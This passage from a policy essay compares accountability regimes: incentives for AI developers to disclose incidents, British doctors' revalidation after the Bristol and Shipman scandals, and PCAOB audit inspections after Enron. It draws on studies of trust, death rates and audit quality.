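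Young adults evidently did not rate Amodei higher than Altman, despite Anthropic's openness. This is weak evidence against admitting problems, because there was no earlier survey to show whether either man's rating had changed, and some respondents may not have known who Amodei was or which company had disclosed what.

A proper experiment would give similar groups of people different news reports about the same fictional developer. One group would read that the developer had announced a break-in by its agents, another that the victim had announced it first, and a control group would read nothing about a break-in. If average trust were 4.0 in the control group, 3.6 after the developer's announcement and 3.1 after the victim's, the announcements would have lowered trust by 0.4 and 0.9 points respectively.

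A developer that cared only about its reputation would confess if the chance of exposure were greater than 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. Below that, it would stay silent, even though confession would damage its reputation less than half as much as exposure. Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers could give it more reason to confess by making exposure more likely. A fine for failing to report would also give it more reason to confess, provided that somebody was likely to discover the failure.

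### Telling earned trust from reassurance

The certification experiments also show that a rise in trust does not prove a duty has worked. Certification raised trust by almost a point, even though the systems were fictional and the certified and uncertified versions did not differ in safety. It was reasonable for participants to give some weight to an expert panel's approval, but they could not know how thorough the panel had been, and a careless panel could have awarded the same logo.

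Suppose that 50 of 100 developers have strong safety practices and 50 have weak ones. A lenient auditor passes every strong developer and 60% of the weak ones, so 80 pass, of which 30 are weak. A stricter auditor passes every strong developer but only 10% of the weak ones, so 55 pass, of which 5 are weak. The public sees a pass in both cases, but 37.5% of the developers passed by the lenient auditor are weak, compared with about 9% of those passed by the stricter one. If people trust both certificates equally, the lenient auditor has made them too confident in the developers it passed.

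Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues surveyed 2,000 Americans about election audits for *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* They found that how an audit was conducted, including who carried it out, affected confidence much more than its findings did, unless it uncovered exceptionally large errors. If people judge AI audits in the same way, an evaluator's independence will help to win their trust, as it should. But a developer could also gain trust from an impressive procedure even if the findings were mediocre.

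A growing difference in trust between careful and careless developers would be a better sign of success than higher average trust. The table gives an invented example in which outside evaluators attack three developers' internal monitoring and record the share of attacks it catches. Before the evaluators publish anything, 30% of the public trusts each developer.

| Developer | Attacks caught | Trust before | Trust after general reassurance | Trust after informative results |
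|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| B | 70% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 30% | 45% | 15% |
| Average | 67% | 30% | 45% | 30% |

General reassurance raises average trust by 15 points, but people still cannot tell company A from company C. Informative results shift trust from C to A but leave the average unchanged, so a pollster who asked only about "AI companies" would wrongly conclude that the evaluations had achieved nothing. That shift would also give C a reason to improve its monitoring. If C did so and the evaluators confirmed it, trust in C should recover.

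Testing for this pattern would require pollsters to ask about named developers repeatedly, and evaluators to publish comparable measurements of each developer. The Generation Lab survey is a start on the polling, with distrust ranging from 65% for Microsoft's Satya Nadella to 81% for Alex Karp of Palantir, a data-analysis company. But its questions were about individuals, whom people may dislike for their politics or wealth. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI have different assignments and rights to publish, so their reports will be hard to compare.

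## British doctors after the Bristol and Shipman scandals

Researchers have had longer to study the effects of regulation on British doctors than on AI developers. Doctors moved from self-regulation to compulsory checks after two scandals in the 1990s. Nearly all doctors now take part, but the checks have had no measurable effect on patients' death rates. Some senior doctors appear to have stopped practising earlier because of the checks.

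### Self-regulation and how it failed

Parliament created the profession's regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC), in 1858. The GMC set standards of education, kept the register of qualified doctors and disciplined those who misbehaved. Once a doctor was registered, it intervened only if somebody complained. Otherwise, it relied on doctors' own ethics and their willingness to report colleagues.

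Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, began raising concerns in 1990 about the death rate in children's heart surgery there, but the surgeons continued to operate until 1995. A public inquiry led by Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that 30 to 35 more babies had died after open-heart surgery at Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have died in a typical unit. The hospital had plenty of data on these deaths, but nobody was clearly responsible for acting on it.

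Harold Shipman, a family doctor in Hyde, near Manchester, murdered patients, usually by injecting them with diamorphine. A jury convicted him of 15 murders in January 2000, and an inquiry led by Dame Janet Smith later put the total at about 250. In 1976 the GMC had let him keep practising after he was convicted of obtaining drugs for his own use. He certified many of his victims' deaths himself, and the doctors who countersigned his cremation forms relied on what he told them. Linda Reynolds, a partner in the same practice as one of those doctors, told the coroner in March 1998 that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated briefly and found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people before a forged will led to his arrest.

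In Bristol, colleagues knew about poor results but could not get anyone to act, while Shipman hid his crimes. A check that deals with one of these problems may do little about the other.

Kennedy's inquiry called for compulsory appraisal, regular renewal of doctors' permission to practise, and public information on how hospitals and their consultants' units performed. In 2004, Smith's inquiry made more than 100 recommendations about the GMC and the monitoring of doctors. She thought that the GMC still put doctors' interests too far ahead of patients', and that the renewal scheme it was about to launch would not really test whether a doctor was fit to practise. She also wanted tighter control of death certificates and dangerous drugs.

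The government then ended doctors' right to elect members of the General Medical Council and gave lay people more seats, according to *Does regulation increase the rate at which doctors leave practice?* (Gutacker, Bloor and colleagues, 2019). The renewal scheme, called revalidation, did not start until December 2012.

### How revalidation works

For revalidation, a doctor collects evidence about their own work each year and discusses it with an appraiser, who is usually another doctor. There is no exam. The evidence covers training, efforts to improve quality, significant events such as mishaps, complaints and compliments, and feedback from colleagues and patients. Doctors need the feedback only once in each five-year cycle.

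The results go to a "responsible officer", a senior doctor whom the employer must appoint. Usually every five years, this officer recommends that the GMC renew the doctor's licence or defer the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part. The GMC then decides. By the end of November 2017 it had approved licence renewals for 184,101 doctors and withdrawn the licences of 3,840 who had not taken part. These figures come from *Evaluating the regulatory impact of medical revalidation* (2018), a three-year study that the GMC commissioned from UMbRELLA, a group of universities and medical bodies.

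A responsible officer cannot recommend against renewing a doctor's licence because of poor performance. Serious cases go through the GMC's separate disciplinary system, known as fitness to practise. This leaves a group of doctors who worry their supervisors but have not done anything that would start a formal process. Walshe, Boyd and colleagues surveyed 374 responsible officers for *Implementing medical revalidation in the United Kingdom* (2017), and 28% had recommended renewing a doctor's licence despite remaining concerns. Some seemed to be deferring such doctors instead, which the GMC's guidance did not allow. A patient who learns that a doctor has passed therefore knows only that the doctor took part and that no known serious concern was outstanding, which is probably less than most patients would assume.

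Some doctors also choose their appraisers, much as AI developers choose their evaluators. In a 2015 survey by UMbRELLA, 36% had done so. The figure was 90% in Wales and 8% in Scotland, so doctors' control over who appraised them varied widely within the same national scheme.

The scheme works best for a doctor with one large employer. It is poorly suited to locums, who fill temporary gaps and may move between hospitals every few weeks. Only 70% of locums in UMbRELLA's survey had ever had an appraisal, compared with 98% of family doctors. Yet many people interviewed for *Evaluating the development of medical revalidation in England* (Archer, Bloor and colleagues, 2018), a government-funded study, thought locums posed a greater risk to patients than permanent staff. Hospitals were often unsure who should investigate a concern about a locum, and sometimes did not pass it on. The study warned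 that stricter supervision in hospitals could encourage some doctors to move to places where nobody watches them closely. The same could happen in AI if the duties covered only the largest developers.

### Changes that doctors reported

In UMbRELLA's survey, 42% of doctors who had had an appraisal said the latest one had led them to change their clinical practice, professional behaviour or learning. An orthopaedic consultant reported slightly altering a surgical technique and reducing blood loss, but such changes were uncommon. Four-fifths of the changes doctors described concerned knowledge, skills and performance, and over half of those were about keeping up to date, mainly through different or additional training. Training can improve care, though reviews of the research that UMbRELLA examined mostly found small to moderate effects.

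The 42% may not apply to the whole profession either. According to the GMC's *Shaping the future of medical revalidation interim report*, 26,171 of the 156,610 doctors invited completed the survey, a response rate of 16.7%. Doctors with strong feelings for or against appraisal were probably more likely to respond.

Responsible officers were more positive. In the survey by Walshe and colleagues, 82% said revalidation had changed how their organisation conducted appraisals, and 46% said it had changed how their organisation dealt with doctors who caused concern. They described better records, more follow-up and more sharing of information. Between two-thirds and three-quarters thought the checks feeding into revalidation, such as clinical audit and the handling of complaints, had improved clinical practice. These officers run the system and owe some of their authority to it, so their opinion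 of its benefits needs support from other evidence. They are more reliable on the organisational changes, which would have partly fixed what went wrong at Bristol. A doctor in Bolsin's position could now take the concern to a named person with a legal duty to deal with it.

### Finding doctors who cause concern

The appraisers in UMbRELLA's survey had appraised 30,536 doctors in the year to March 2015. They formally passed on concerns about 528 of them (1.7%) and had concerns about another 1,592 (5.2%) but did not pass those concerns on. Most appraisers with concerns they did not pass on said they had dealt with all of them within the appraisal.

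That is a respectable number of problems for conversations between colleagues to uncover, but according to the GMC's summary, the most common concern was a lack of "reflective practice", meaning that the doctor had not thought enough about their own work, or had not shown it. Doctors must bring evidence of reflection to an appraisal, so some of these concerns may have been about how well they completed the appraisal. Appraisers also found many problems with health and working conditions. These can endanger patients, and a doctor may find them easier to mention to a sympathetic colleague than to a manager.

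Appraisal and revalidation rarely brought serious concerns about doctors to light. Archer and colleagues examined about 100 recently closed cases involving family doctors in five areas of England, most of which had started with a patient's complaint. Investigators quite often found other faults that nobody had reported, which suggests that similar faults go unnoticed where no patient complains. About half the cases ended with a recommendation that the doctor discuss the matter at their next appraisal, but nobody could check that this happened.

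If revalidation caught problems early, employers should eventually need to refer fewer doctors to the GMC's disciplinary system. Referrals by employers rose between 2009 and 2012, as revalidation approached, and then fell back to their earlier level. UMbRELLA found no evidence that they had dropped further because employers were solving problems sooner. In a survey by Walshe and colleagues, 34% of responsible officers said more doctors causing concern had come to light since 2012, and only 3% said the number had fallen. The officers may have become better at finding such doctors or more nervous about ignoring them, but the survey doesn't show which.

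### Death rates

Archer and colleagues used hospital records from 2008 to 2015 to look for an effect of revalidation on patients. They tracked deaths, readmissions and similar measures for six groups of patients, including people treated for heart attacks, strokes, pneumonia and hip fractures. Consultants, the most senior hospital doctors, came up for revalidation on different dates, so the researchers could check whether a consultant's results improved around their own date rather than just comparing England before and after 2012.

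Death rates fell for all six groups during the period, but researchers found that revalidation had no effect on the trend, either overall or among consultants who had performed poorly before the policy. Someone who compared only the figures from before and after 2012 could easily have credited revalidation with the decline.

The researchers could have missed a modest benefit. In earlier work on the same six groups, they had found that differences between doctors and between hospitals explained at most 11% of the variation in almost every outcome. The rest came from chance and from differences between patients that the records did not capture. If revalidation had removed a tenth of the variation due to doctors and hospitals, total variation would have fallen by only about 1%. The method would also miss improvements that consultants made years before their own revalidation date because they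 knew it was coming. The study is strong evidence against a large effect on these outcomes within three years, but much weaker evidence against a small or slow one.

### Time spent and doctors lost

In a national survey cited by Gutacker and colleagues, doctors reported spending an average of 26.4 hours preparing for and attending their latest appraisal. In a hospital with 500 doctors, this comes to 13,200 hours a year, or the working time of seven or eight full-time doctors. Not all of this time displaced useful work, because doctors already spent some time on appraisals before 2012 and some found the discussion useful. The responsible officers in Walshe and colleagues' survey each spent another 5.1 hours a week on revalidation.

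Before revalidation began, the Department of Health estimated that it would cost £97 million a year. The department assumed that appraisals would take doctors less time under revalidation, but they generally took more. It also assumed that 3.7 million patients would each gain the equivalent of half a day in good health. Archer and colleagues found nothing to support that figure and could not show that revalidation was worth its cost.

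Gutacker and colleagues looked for a less obvious drawback, the loss of doctors, by tracking 19,334 consultants from 2009 to 2015. Over that period, 3,452 stopped treating patients in English NHS hospitals. After the policy began, consultants awaiting their first decision left at 2.33 times the earlier rate, allowing for age, sex, specialty and workload. If 3% of a group would otherwise have left in a year, that ratio implies that about 7% did. The ratio fell to 1.85 after a consultant passed. Archer and colleagues report that it was highest, at 3.51, for consultants whose responsible officer had deferred the decision or reported them for not taking part.

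The government was also tightening the tax limits on large pensions in these years, which gave senior doctors another reason to retire and may explain part of the increase. But consultants who had passed left at a lower rate than those still awaiting their first decision, as would happen if some doctors retired to avoid the process. Consultants who already planned to retire would also have had little reason to complete it, so the difference suggests avoidance but doesn't prove it.

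The researchers tested whether the worst doctors were leaving by comparing death rates, before and after the policy, among the patients of consultants who left and those who stayed. They found no statistically significant difference. Revalidation seems to have led some experienced doctors to leave the health service without making the remaining group any safer.

The GMC's own figures look more dramatic but are harder to interpret. Doctors gave up 7,994 licences in the three years before revalidation and 33,148 in the three and a half years after it began. Many of these doctors had probably stopped practising long before and saw no point in having appraisals to keep a licence they did not use.

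### Whether revalidation would have caught Shipman

Many doctors believe that revalidation is meant to stop another Shipman and that it would fail. A psychiatrist told UMbRELLA that Shipman "would have ticked all the boxes and sailed through the process".

Appraisal would almost certainly not have exposed Shipman. He was popular, so his patients would probably have given him excellent feedback. He could have attended courses, and he would have chosen which mishaps to discuss. Families who suspected nothing would not have complained. Family doctors do not have to show at appraisal how many of their patients have died, and an appraiser who sees only what the doctor brings has little chance of discovering deliberate deception.

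A responsible officer might have saved lives. When Reynolds became suspicious in 1998, she went to the coroner, who called the police. Today she could also tell Shipman's responsible officer, a doctor with the authority to investigate and enough medical knowledge to ask why so many patients had died suddenly at home. But the warning would still have come from an alert colleague.

Counting deaths would be a more direct way to find a murderer than appraising every doctor in the country. Suppose a practice would be expected to have 30 deaths a year, given the age of its patients, but has 50. Chance alone would produce at least 50 deaths a year in about one such practice in 1,900, or about five in 10,000. Others would reach that number for ordinary reasons, such as having a nursing home nearby. Someone would have to look into every practice with that many deaths, but this would take far less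 work than the appraisals.

The complaint about Shipman is therefore fair against anyone who promised that revalidation would stop a doctor like him, but it is a weaker objection to revalidation as a whole. Most unsafe doctors are not murderers, and a doctor who is out of date or ill has less to hide and may accept help.

### Defensive reactions

McGivern and Fischer (2012), in *Reactivity and reactions to regulatory transparency in medicine, psychotherapy and counselling*, studied how professionals responded to rules meant to make their work visible to outsiders. They drew on 51 interviews with doctors, psychotherapists and counsellors between 2008 and 2010, before revalidation began. They argue that such rules simplify the work and remove it from its context, which changes how practitioners think about it and leads them to practise defensively. For instance, a counsellor might write notes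 with a future disciplinary hearing in mind and leave out the doubts that would help a colleague understand the case.

Interviews like these can explain how regulation leads to defensive practice, but they cannot show how common it is or whether it harms patients. People who dislike a form of regulation also have a reason to describe it as harmful. Still, UMbRELLA's later interviews suggest that McGivern and Fischer had identified a real problem. A family doctor said appraisal had made doctors better at recording their reflections, but not necessarily better at reflecting. Others thought weak doctors could present what the appraiser needed to see and then carry on as before.

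Appraisers were in an awkward position too. They are supposed to open the meeting by warning the doctor that appraisers must report serious concerns to the GMC. One told UMbRELLA that they deliberately left this warning out because people would not speak openly in a meeting that felt like an inquisition. Archer and colleagues also met people who did not want the "safe space" of a confidential appraisal used to raise concerns. A doctor who admits a mistake to an appraiser may learn from it, but could also be giving evidence against themselves. The designers of revalidation wanted the same conversation to help good doctors improve and to identify bad ones, and never fully settled which purpose should take priority.

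### Publishing surgeons' death rates

Nearly all the evidence used in revalidation is private. Kennedy's inquiry had also wanted the public to see how hospitals and surgeons' units performed. Heart surgery was an obvious place to start because its main failure, the patient's death, is easy to count. New York and Pennsylvania had already begun publishing death rates after heart surgery in the early 1990s, in what Americans call report cards.

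Raw death rates are unfair to surgeons who accept the sickest patients. Statisticians correct for this by risk adjustment, which compares the number of deaths with the number a model predicts from patients' age, illnesses and other recorded factors. Suppose low-risk patients have a 1% chance of dying and high-risk patients a 10% chance. Surgeon A operates on 90 low-risk and 10 high-risk patients, so the model predicts 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 deaths. Surgeon B operates on 50 of each, so the model predicts 0.5 + 5.0 = 5.5 deaths. If three of A's patients die and four of B's, A has the lower death rate. But A had 1.58 times as many deaths as predicted and B only 0.73 times as many, so B appears to be the better surgeon.

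The adjustment accounts only for the risk factors in the model. Suppose half of B's high-risk patients are frail in a way that any surgeon would notice but the model does not record. Their real risk is 15%, and the other half's is 5%. B could improve the published figures by refusing to operate on the 25 frail patients. The table shows what would happen if B were an exactly average surgeon and 30% of frail patients died without an operation.

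| | B operates on all 100 | B refuses the 25 frail patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths the model predicts | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Deaths after surgery | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| Published ratio of actual to predicted deaths | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Deaths among patients refused surgery | 0 | 7.5 |
| All deaths | 5.5 | 9.25 |

Surgeon B now looks outstanding, although B's skill has not changed and more people have died. A researcher can detect this only by counting everyone who might have had the operation, including those who did not.

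In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) took this approach. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with states that had no report cards, using national data on patients at risk of heart surgery who were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. After publication began, surgeons and hospitals selected healthier patients for surgery. Patients also ended up in hospitals better suited to their needs. But overall, care became more expensive and patients' health got worse, with the sickest harmed most. They concluded that the report cards had harmed patients "at least in the short run".

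The British evidence is more encouraging. Bridgewater, Grayson and colleagues (2007), in *Has the publication of cardiac surgery outcome data been associated with changes in practice?*, analysed 25,730 first-time coronary bypass operations by 30 surgeons between April 1997 and March 2005, a period in which publication began. Deaths fell from 2.4% of patients to 1.8%, even though the predicted rate rose from 3.0% to 3.5%. Surgeons did not operate on fewer high-risk patients.

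Both studies may be right. American surgeons and hospitals compete for patients, so a poor rating could cost them money. NHS surgeons receive a salary and treat patients referred by other doctors, so they have less to gain from turning someone away. The surgeons in north-west England had also been collecting and comparing risk-adjusted results since 1997, before the public saw any figures, which gave them time to develop trust in the adjustment and learn from one another.

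But the British study was less able to detect the harm that Dranove and colleagues found, because it covered only patients who had surgery. A frail patient whom a surgeon declined, or whom a cardiologist never referred, would not appear in it. The predicted death rate could have risen partly because surgeons recorded risk factors more thoroughly once the figures affected their reputations. That would improve the ratio of actual to predicted deaths without helping any patients, although it could not explain the fall in actual deaths. Bridgewater and colleagues also had no comparison region where results went unpublished, and death rates after heart surgery were falling in many places as techniques improved. Several of the researchers were heart surgeons in the hospitals they studied.

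The American design gives stronger evidence about the effect of publication itself. The British study still shows that results can be published without surgeons visibly avoiding high-risk patients, at least when the surgeons help to design the measure and don't compete for business.

Even with honest risk adjustment, one year of results is weak evidence about a single surgeon. The surgeons in north-west England each averaged about 107 of these operations a year. With 100 operations and a 2% risk of death, an average surgeon expects two deaths but has about a one in seven chance of four or more. Some competent surgeons will therefore appear twice as dangerous as they are. Archer and colleagues also warned that consultants usually treat too few comparable patients for their individual performance to be measured reliably. Pooling several years of results helps, but delays the discovery of a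 surgeon whose work has recently deteriorated.

Anyone who publishes safety scores for AI developers will face a version of the selection problem. A developer that wants a better score might avoid the hardest tests, or argue that its most dangerous model falls outside the category that evaluators measure. Evaluators would need to know which systems and tests the developer left out, just as Dranove and colleagues needed to know about patients who never had surgery.

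### Trust in doctors

Ipsos' *Veracity Index 2025* (2025) continues a British poll, begun in 1983, of whether people trust members of various professions to tell the truth. About 1,000 adults are interviewed each year. More than four in five people trusted doctors in 1983, and about nine in ten did for much of the 2000s and 2010s. In 2025 doctors ranked third, behind nurses and engineers. Trust in politicians fell from 18% in 1983 to 9% in 2025.

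Trust in doctors was already very high while they regulated themselves, and it had risen before revalidation began, so the survey results are weak evidence that the reforms succeeded. Trust also stayed high through the Bristol and Shipman inquiries. Archer and colleagues looked for an effect in the series and found trust largely unchanged in recent years. With about 1,000 people in each survey, a change of two or three points could be due to chance. The pollsters also switched from face-to-face interviews to telephone in 2013 and from 2020 to 2023, which may have affected the answers.

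The question is also not ideal for this purpose, because someone can believe that doctors tell the truth and still doubt that their own doctor is up to date. Nuffield Trust's *Patient experience* tracks NHS surveys that ask patients whether they have confidence and trust in the clinicians treating them. These surveys come closer to measuring what revalidation is supposed to guarantee, but the answers also depend on how long patients wait and how much time the doctor has for them.

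Most patients may not know the checks exist. In a very small GMC survey of patient and public representatives, 11 of the 17 who answered the question thought that patients had never heard of revalidation or did not understand its purpose.

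## Company auditors after Enron

Until 2002, the firms that audit American companies reviewed one another's work. After two large accounting frauds, Congress put a public inspectorate in charge of the auditors. Researchers have found clearer benefits from this change than from the revalidation of British doctors. Auditors reported more of the problems they were supposed to find, and investors reacted more strongly to audited profits. But another part of the reform was expensive for small companies, and the inspectorate's latest results are hard to interpret.

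### Auditors reviewing one another

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fairly stated. Investors cannot repeat the audit, so they must take its quality largely on trust. Before the post-Enron reforms, another audit firm reviewed each large audit firm every three years, and the profession paid for the scheme. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, note that critics often complained of the scheme's weak enforcement and lack of independence.

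Enron, an energy-trading company that had hidden large debts in partnerships outside its accounts, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the audit in 2000 and $27 million from other services to Enron. Andersen therefore risked losing a large income if it quarrelled with Enron's managers. Deloitte, a rival firm, had recently passed Andersen in a peer review. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and the firm collapsed in 2002.

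In June 2002 WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, admitted recording about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. The method was simple, but Andersen missed it, and WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud. At Bristol, too, colleagues had been the first to notice the deaths.

### What Congress changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Most of the board's money comes from a fee on listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets, appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

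The act also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems. They can still sell a client tax advice if its audit committee, a group of directors, approves. Companies still pay their own auditors, an arrangement that economists later tested in Gujarat.

Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the routines that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as having a second person approve a payment. At larger companies, the auditor must also give a separate opinion on these controls. If the auditor finds a serious flaw, known as a material weakness, the opinion must be adverse.

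### How an inspection works

The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms every three years. At each of the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), inspectors work all year and review 50 to 60 audits, according to National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now*. They choose audits by risk, looking for companies in struggling industries or with complicated recent deals. They usually examine only the riskier parts of each audit.

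Inspectors read the audit team's working papers, which record what the team tested and why it accepted the managers' figures. They then question the team. Other inspectors examine the firm as a whole, including how it trains staff, chooses clients and pays partners. Pay matters because a partner who earns more by keeping clients happy has a reason to avoid arguments with them.

If inspectors think an audit was deficient, the audit firm can respond before the inspectors write their report. It then has 30 days to challenge the draft with the board and another 30 to ask the SEC for a review, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) explains. All these exchanges are confidential.

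Part I of the published report describes deficient audits without naming the companies. Part I.A covers the most serious findings, where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, although the accounts may still have been correct. The firm must do the missing work and fix its approach in future audits.

Criticisms of the firm's overall quality control go into Part II, which stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a strong reason to act quickly, but investors may never learn about a fault that lasted years. California keeps AI developers' incident reports out of public records whether or not the developers fix the problems.

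Bad inspection reports do not seem to drive clients away from audit firms. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman examined 483 reports and found that firms with negative ones did not lose market share, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. But critical findings do hurt individual auditors' pay and chances of promotion. The chairs of companies' audit committees also told the PCAOB in 2025 that they used inspection reports to compare firms (Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*), though some may have said so out of politeness, since the PCAOB writes the reports.

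### Whether audits improved

Every American firm that audits listed companies is open to inspection by the PCAOB, so researchers have no exempt American firms for comparison. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors from their home countries, and some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect those auditors. Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection reported more material weaknesses and more doubts about whether clients would survive, and that their clients manipulated profits less.

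One of these measures, the auditor's warning that a client may not survive, is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compared common measures with the PCAOB's findings on individual audits, and found that audits with this warning were more likely to be deficient. Some auditors may use the warning to protect themselves if the company fails. Countries that exclude American inspectors may also differ from the others in ways that affect audits.

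Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, studied foreign auditors' clients in 55 countries, excluding those listed in America. These clients' audits also improved after the auditor's first inspection. If the auditors had merely tidied the files that inspectors might read, their audits of these companies should not have improved.

The best U.S. evidence concerns audits of internal controls. The PCAOB's first rules for these audits required so much work that its own inspectors found them inefficient and too costly. In 2007 it adopted new rules that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas. Adverse opinions then became much rarer, and the SEC wondered whether companies had improved or auditors had stopped finding the problems. In 2010 the PCAOB told inspectors to examine these audits more closely.

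The table gives figures for the Big Four from *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015). The middle column covers companies that later had to correct their accounts, which suggests that their controls had been weak.

| Year | Adverse opinions, all clients | Adverse opinions, clients that later corrected their accounts | Inspected audits with faults in the work on controls |
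|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10.0% | 19.9% | Not available |
| 2010 | 1.9% | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 2013 | 3.6% | 9.0% | 32.7% |

The last column rose more than eightfold in three years, largely because inspectors were looking harder.

DeFond and Lennox tested whether audit firms issued more adverse opinions after receiving more criticism for their work on controls. They used 13,933 opinions on controls from 2010 to 2013 and allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion rose from 2.0% to 5.2% as the share of deficient audits in a firm's inspection report rose from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

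Companies that had misstated their accounts became more likely to receive an adverse opinion, as should happen if auditors are finding real weaknesses. Audit firms that issued more adverse opinions did not get better results at their next inspection, so they had little to gain by issuing them just to look strict.

Inspections made auditors noticeably better at finding problems in companies' internal controls, but auditors still missed most of these problems. Even in 2013, the Big Four gave clean opinions on controls to 91% of the clients that later corrected their accounts.

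DeFond and Lennox had earlier found that Sarbanes-Oxley also improved audits by pushing small, low-quality firms to stop auditing listed companies, a finding they cite in the 2017 journal version of their paper. There was no sign that revalidation pushed out weaker consultants in the same way.

### How investors reacted

Gipper and colleagues used share prices to test whether investors' trust had changed. When a company announces an annual profit that differs from what analysts expected, its share price moves, and it should move more for the same surprise if investors find the figures more believable. The size of this reaction is called the earnings response coefficient.

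The researchers compared 4,289 companies that had American auditors with 579 foreign companies that had American listings but whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. They measured share price changes over the three days around each earnings announcement. Before inspections began, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the prices of companies with American auditors by 3.7%. Afterwards it moved them by about 4.4%, an increase of roughly a fifth relative to the foreign companies.

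The estimated increase was small and uncertain after the limited inspections of 2003, and became clearer once full inspections started in 2004. Other events could have contributed, since Congress had passed a package of reforms and people were more careful after Enron. But the increase was even larger among companies exempt from the auditor's opinion on controls required by Section 404, so that section is an unlikely explanation. Andersen's former clients, which had the most reason to show they could be trusted, did not account for the increase either.

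Gipper and colleagues also ran a test without any foreign companies. The PCAOB spread its first inspections of small audit firms over three years, so the researchers could compare the clients of firms it had already inspected with the clients of firms it had not yet inspected. Reactions to earnings again grew after inspection. This sample was much smaller, with 1,338 annual observations.

This is a behavioural measure of trust, the kind O'Neill preferred to polls. An investor who buys shares because of false profits loses money, while a person who tells a pollster that auditors are honest risks nothing. The measure also separates belief in the accounts from general goodwill towards American companies. Goodwill alone would push share prices up after good and bad news alike, whereas greater belief in the accounts will make prices rise further after good news and fall further after bad news.

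Investors could have been wrong to trust the figures more, so the result is most convincing alongside the evidence that audits themselves improved. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser, though they used public data. A similar test for AI would measure whether corporate customers or insurers react more strongly to a developer's safety results, good or bad, once outsiders have checked them.

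### What Section 404 cost small companies

The costs of Section 404 are easiest to see among small companies, because the SEC let some of them wait. American companies could delay compliance if their public float, the value of the shares that outside investors hold, was under $75 million. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this threshold to separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time. Companies that had to comply reported their profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but they also incurred real costs. Overall, compliance reduced the market value of small companies, so their investors apparently thought the extra reliability was worth less than it cost.

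Companies also change their size to avoid such rules. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) describes a study that estimated compliance costs from the number of companies that kept their public float just below a threshold. For a company that barely benefited from staying below $25 million, where fuller disclosure begins, the estimated cost of complying was $26,000 a year, or 7.8% of its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. An AI developer could similarly try to stay under California's $500 million revenue threshold, but it would have to give up sales.

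In 2020 the SEC exempted most companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue from the auditor's opinion on controls. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (Whited, 2024) found no evidence that their controls or accounts got worse afterwards. Few of them chose to pay for the opinion anyway. The result might partly reflect companies finding fewer weaknesses to report once auditors stopped testing their controls. But the study also looked for misstated accounts and unusual accounting adjustments, and found no increase in either. The case for a compulsory audit of controls looks weak for very small companies.

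Nobody has added up the act's total costs and benefits. Coates and Srinivasan, reviewing the research in *SOX after Ten Years*, concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but they found only weak evidence that the act had caused this. They found research on its overall value to society inconclusive.

### Paperwork or better evidence

Auditors often criticise inspections harshly. DeFond and Lennox cite three interview studies from 2015 in which auditors said that most findings reflected differences in professional judgement, and that inspectors lacked the expertise and incentives to find important faults. Auditors have also complained that inspectors mark them down for work they did but failed to write up. If so, auditors have a strong incentive to spend time documenting their work for the inspector instead of examining the client.

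The PCAOB disputes this, saying that its inspectors accept other persuasive evidence that an auditor carried out an undocumented test, but not the auditor's word alone. This rule is reasonable because an inspector who arrives months later cannot otherwise tell whether the auditor did the work.

DeFond and Lennox's findings suggest that auditors did more testing or judged the results more strictly. If inspections had improved only the paperwork, auditors would have had no reason to issue more adverse opinions, because recording a test better doesn't change its result.

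Fees also rose at the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, so their extra work probably came at least partly from extra hours that clients paid for, and less from time taken away from other tasks. Smaller audit firms also issued more adverse opinions after criticism, but their fees did not rise significantly. They may have accepted lower profits or cut back on something else, so it is more plausible that they took time away from other tasks.

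Documentation is also unusually likely to improve auditing, because an audit consists largely of gathering and recording evidence. The form that Provan's apprentice filled in had much less to do with preventing an injury. Unlike a general description of a company's approach to safety, an AI developer's record of how it tested a safeguard resembles an auditor's working papers if an outsider can use it to repeat the test.

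### The leak at KPMG

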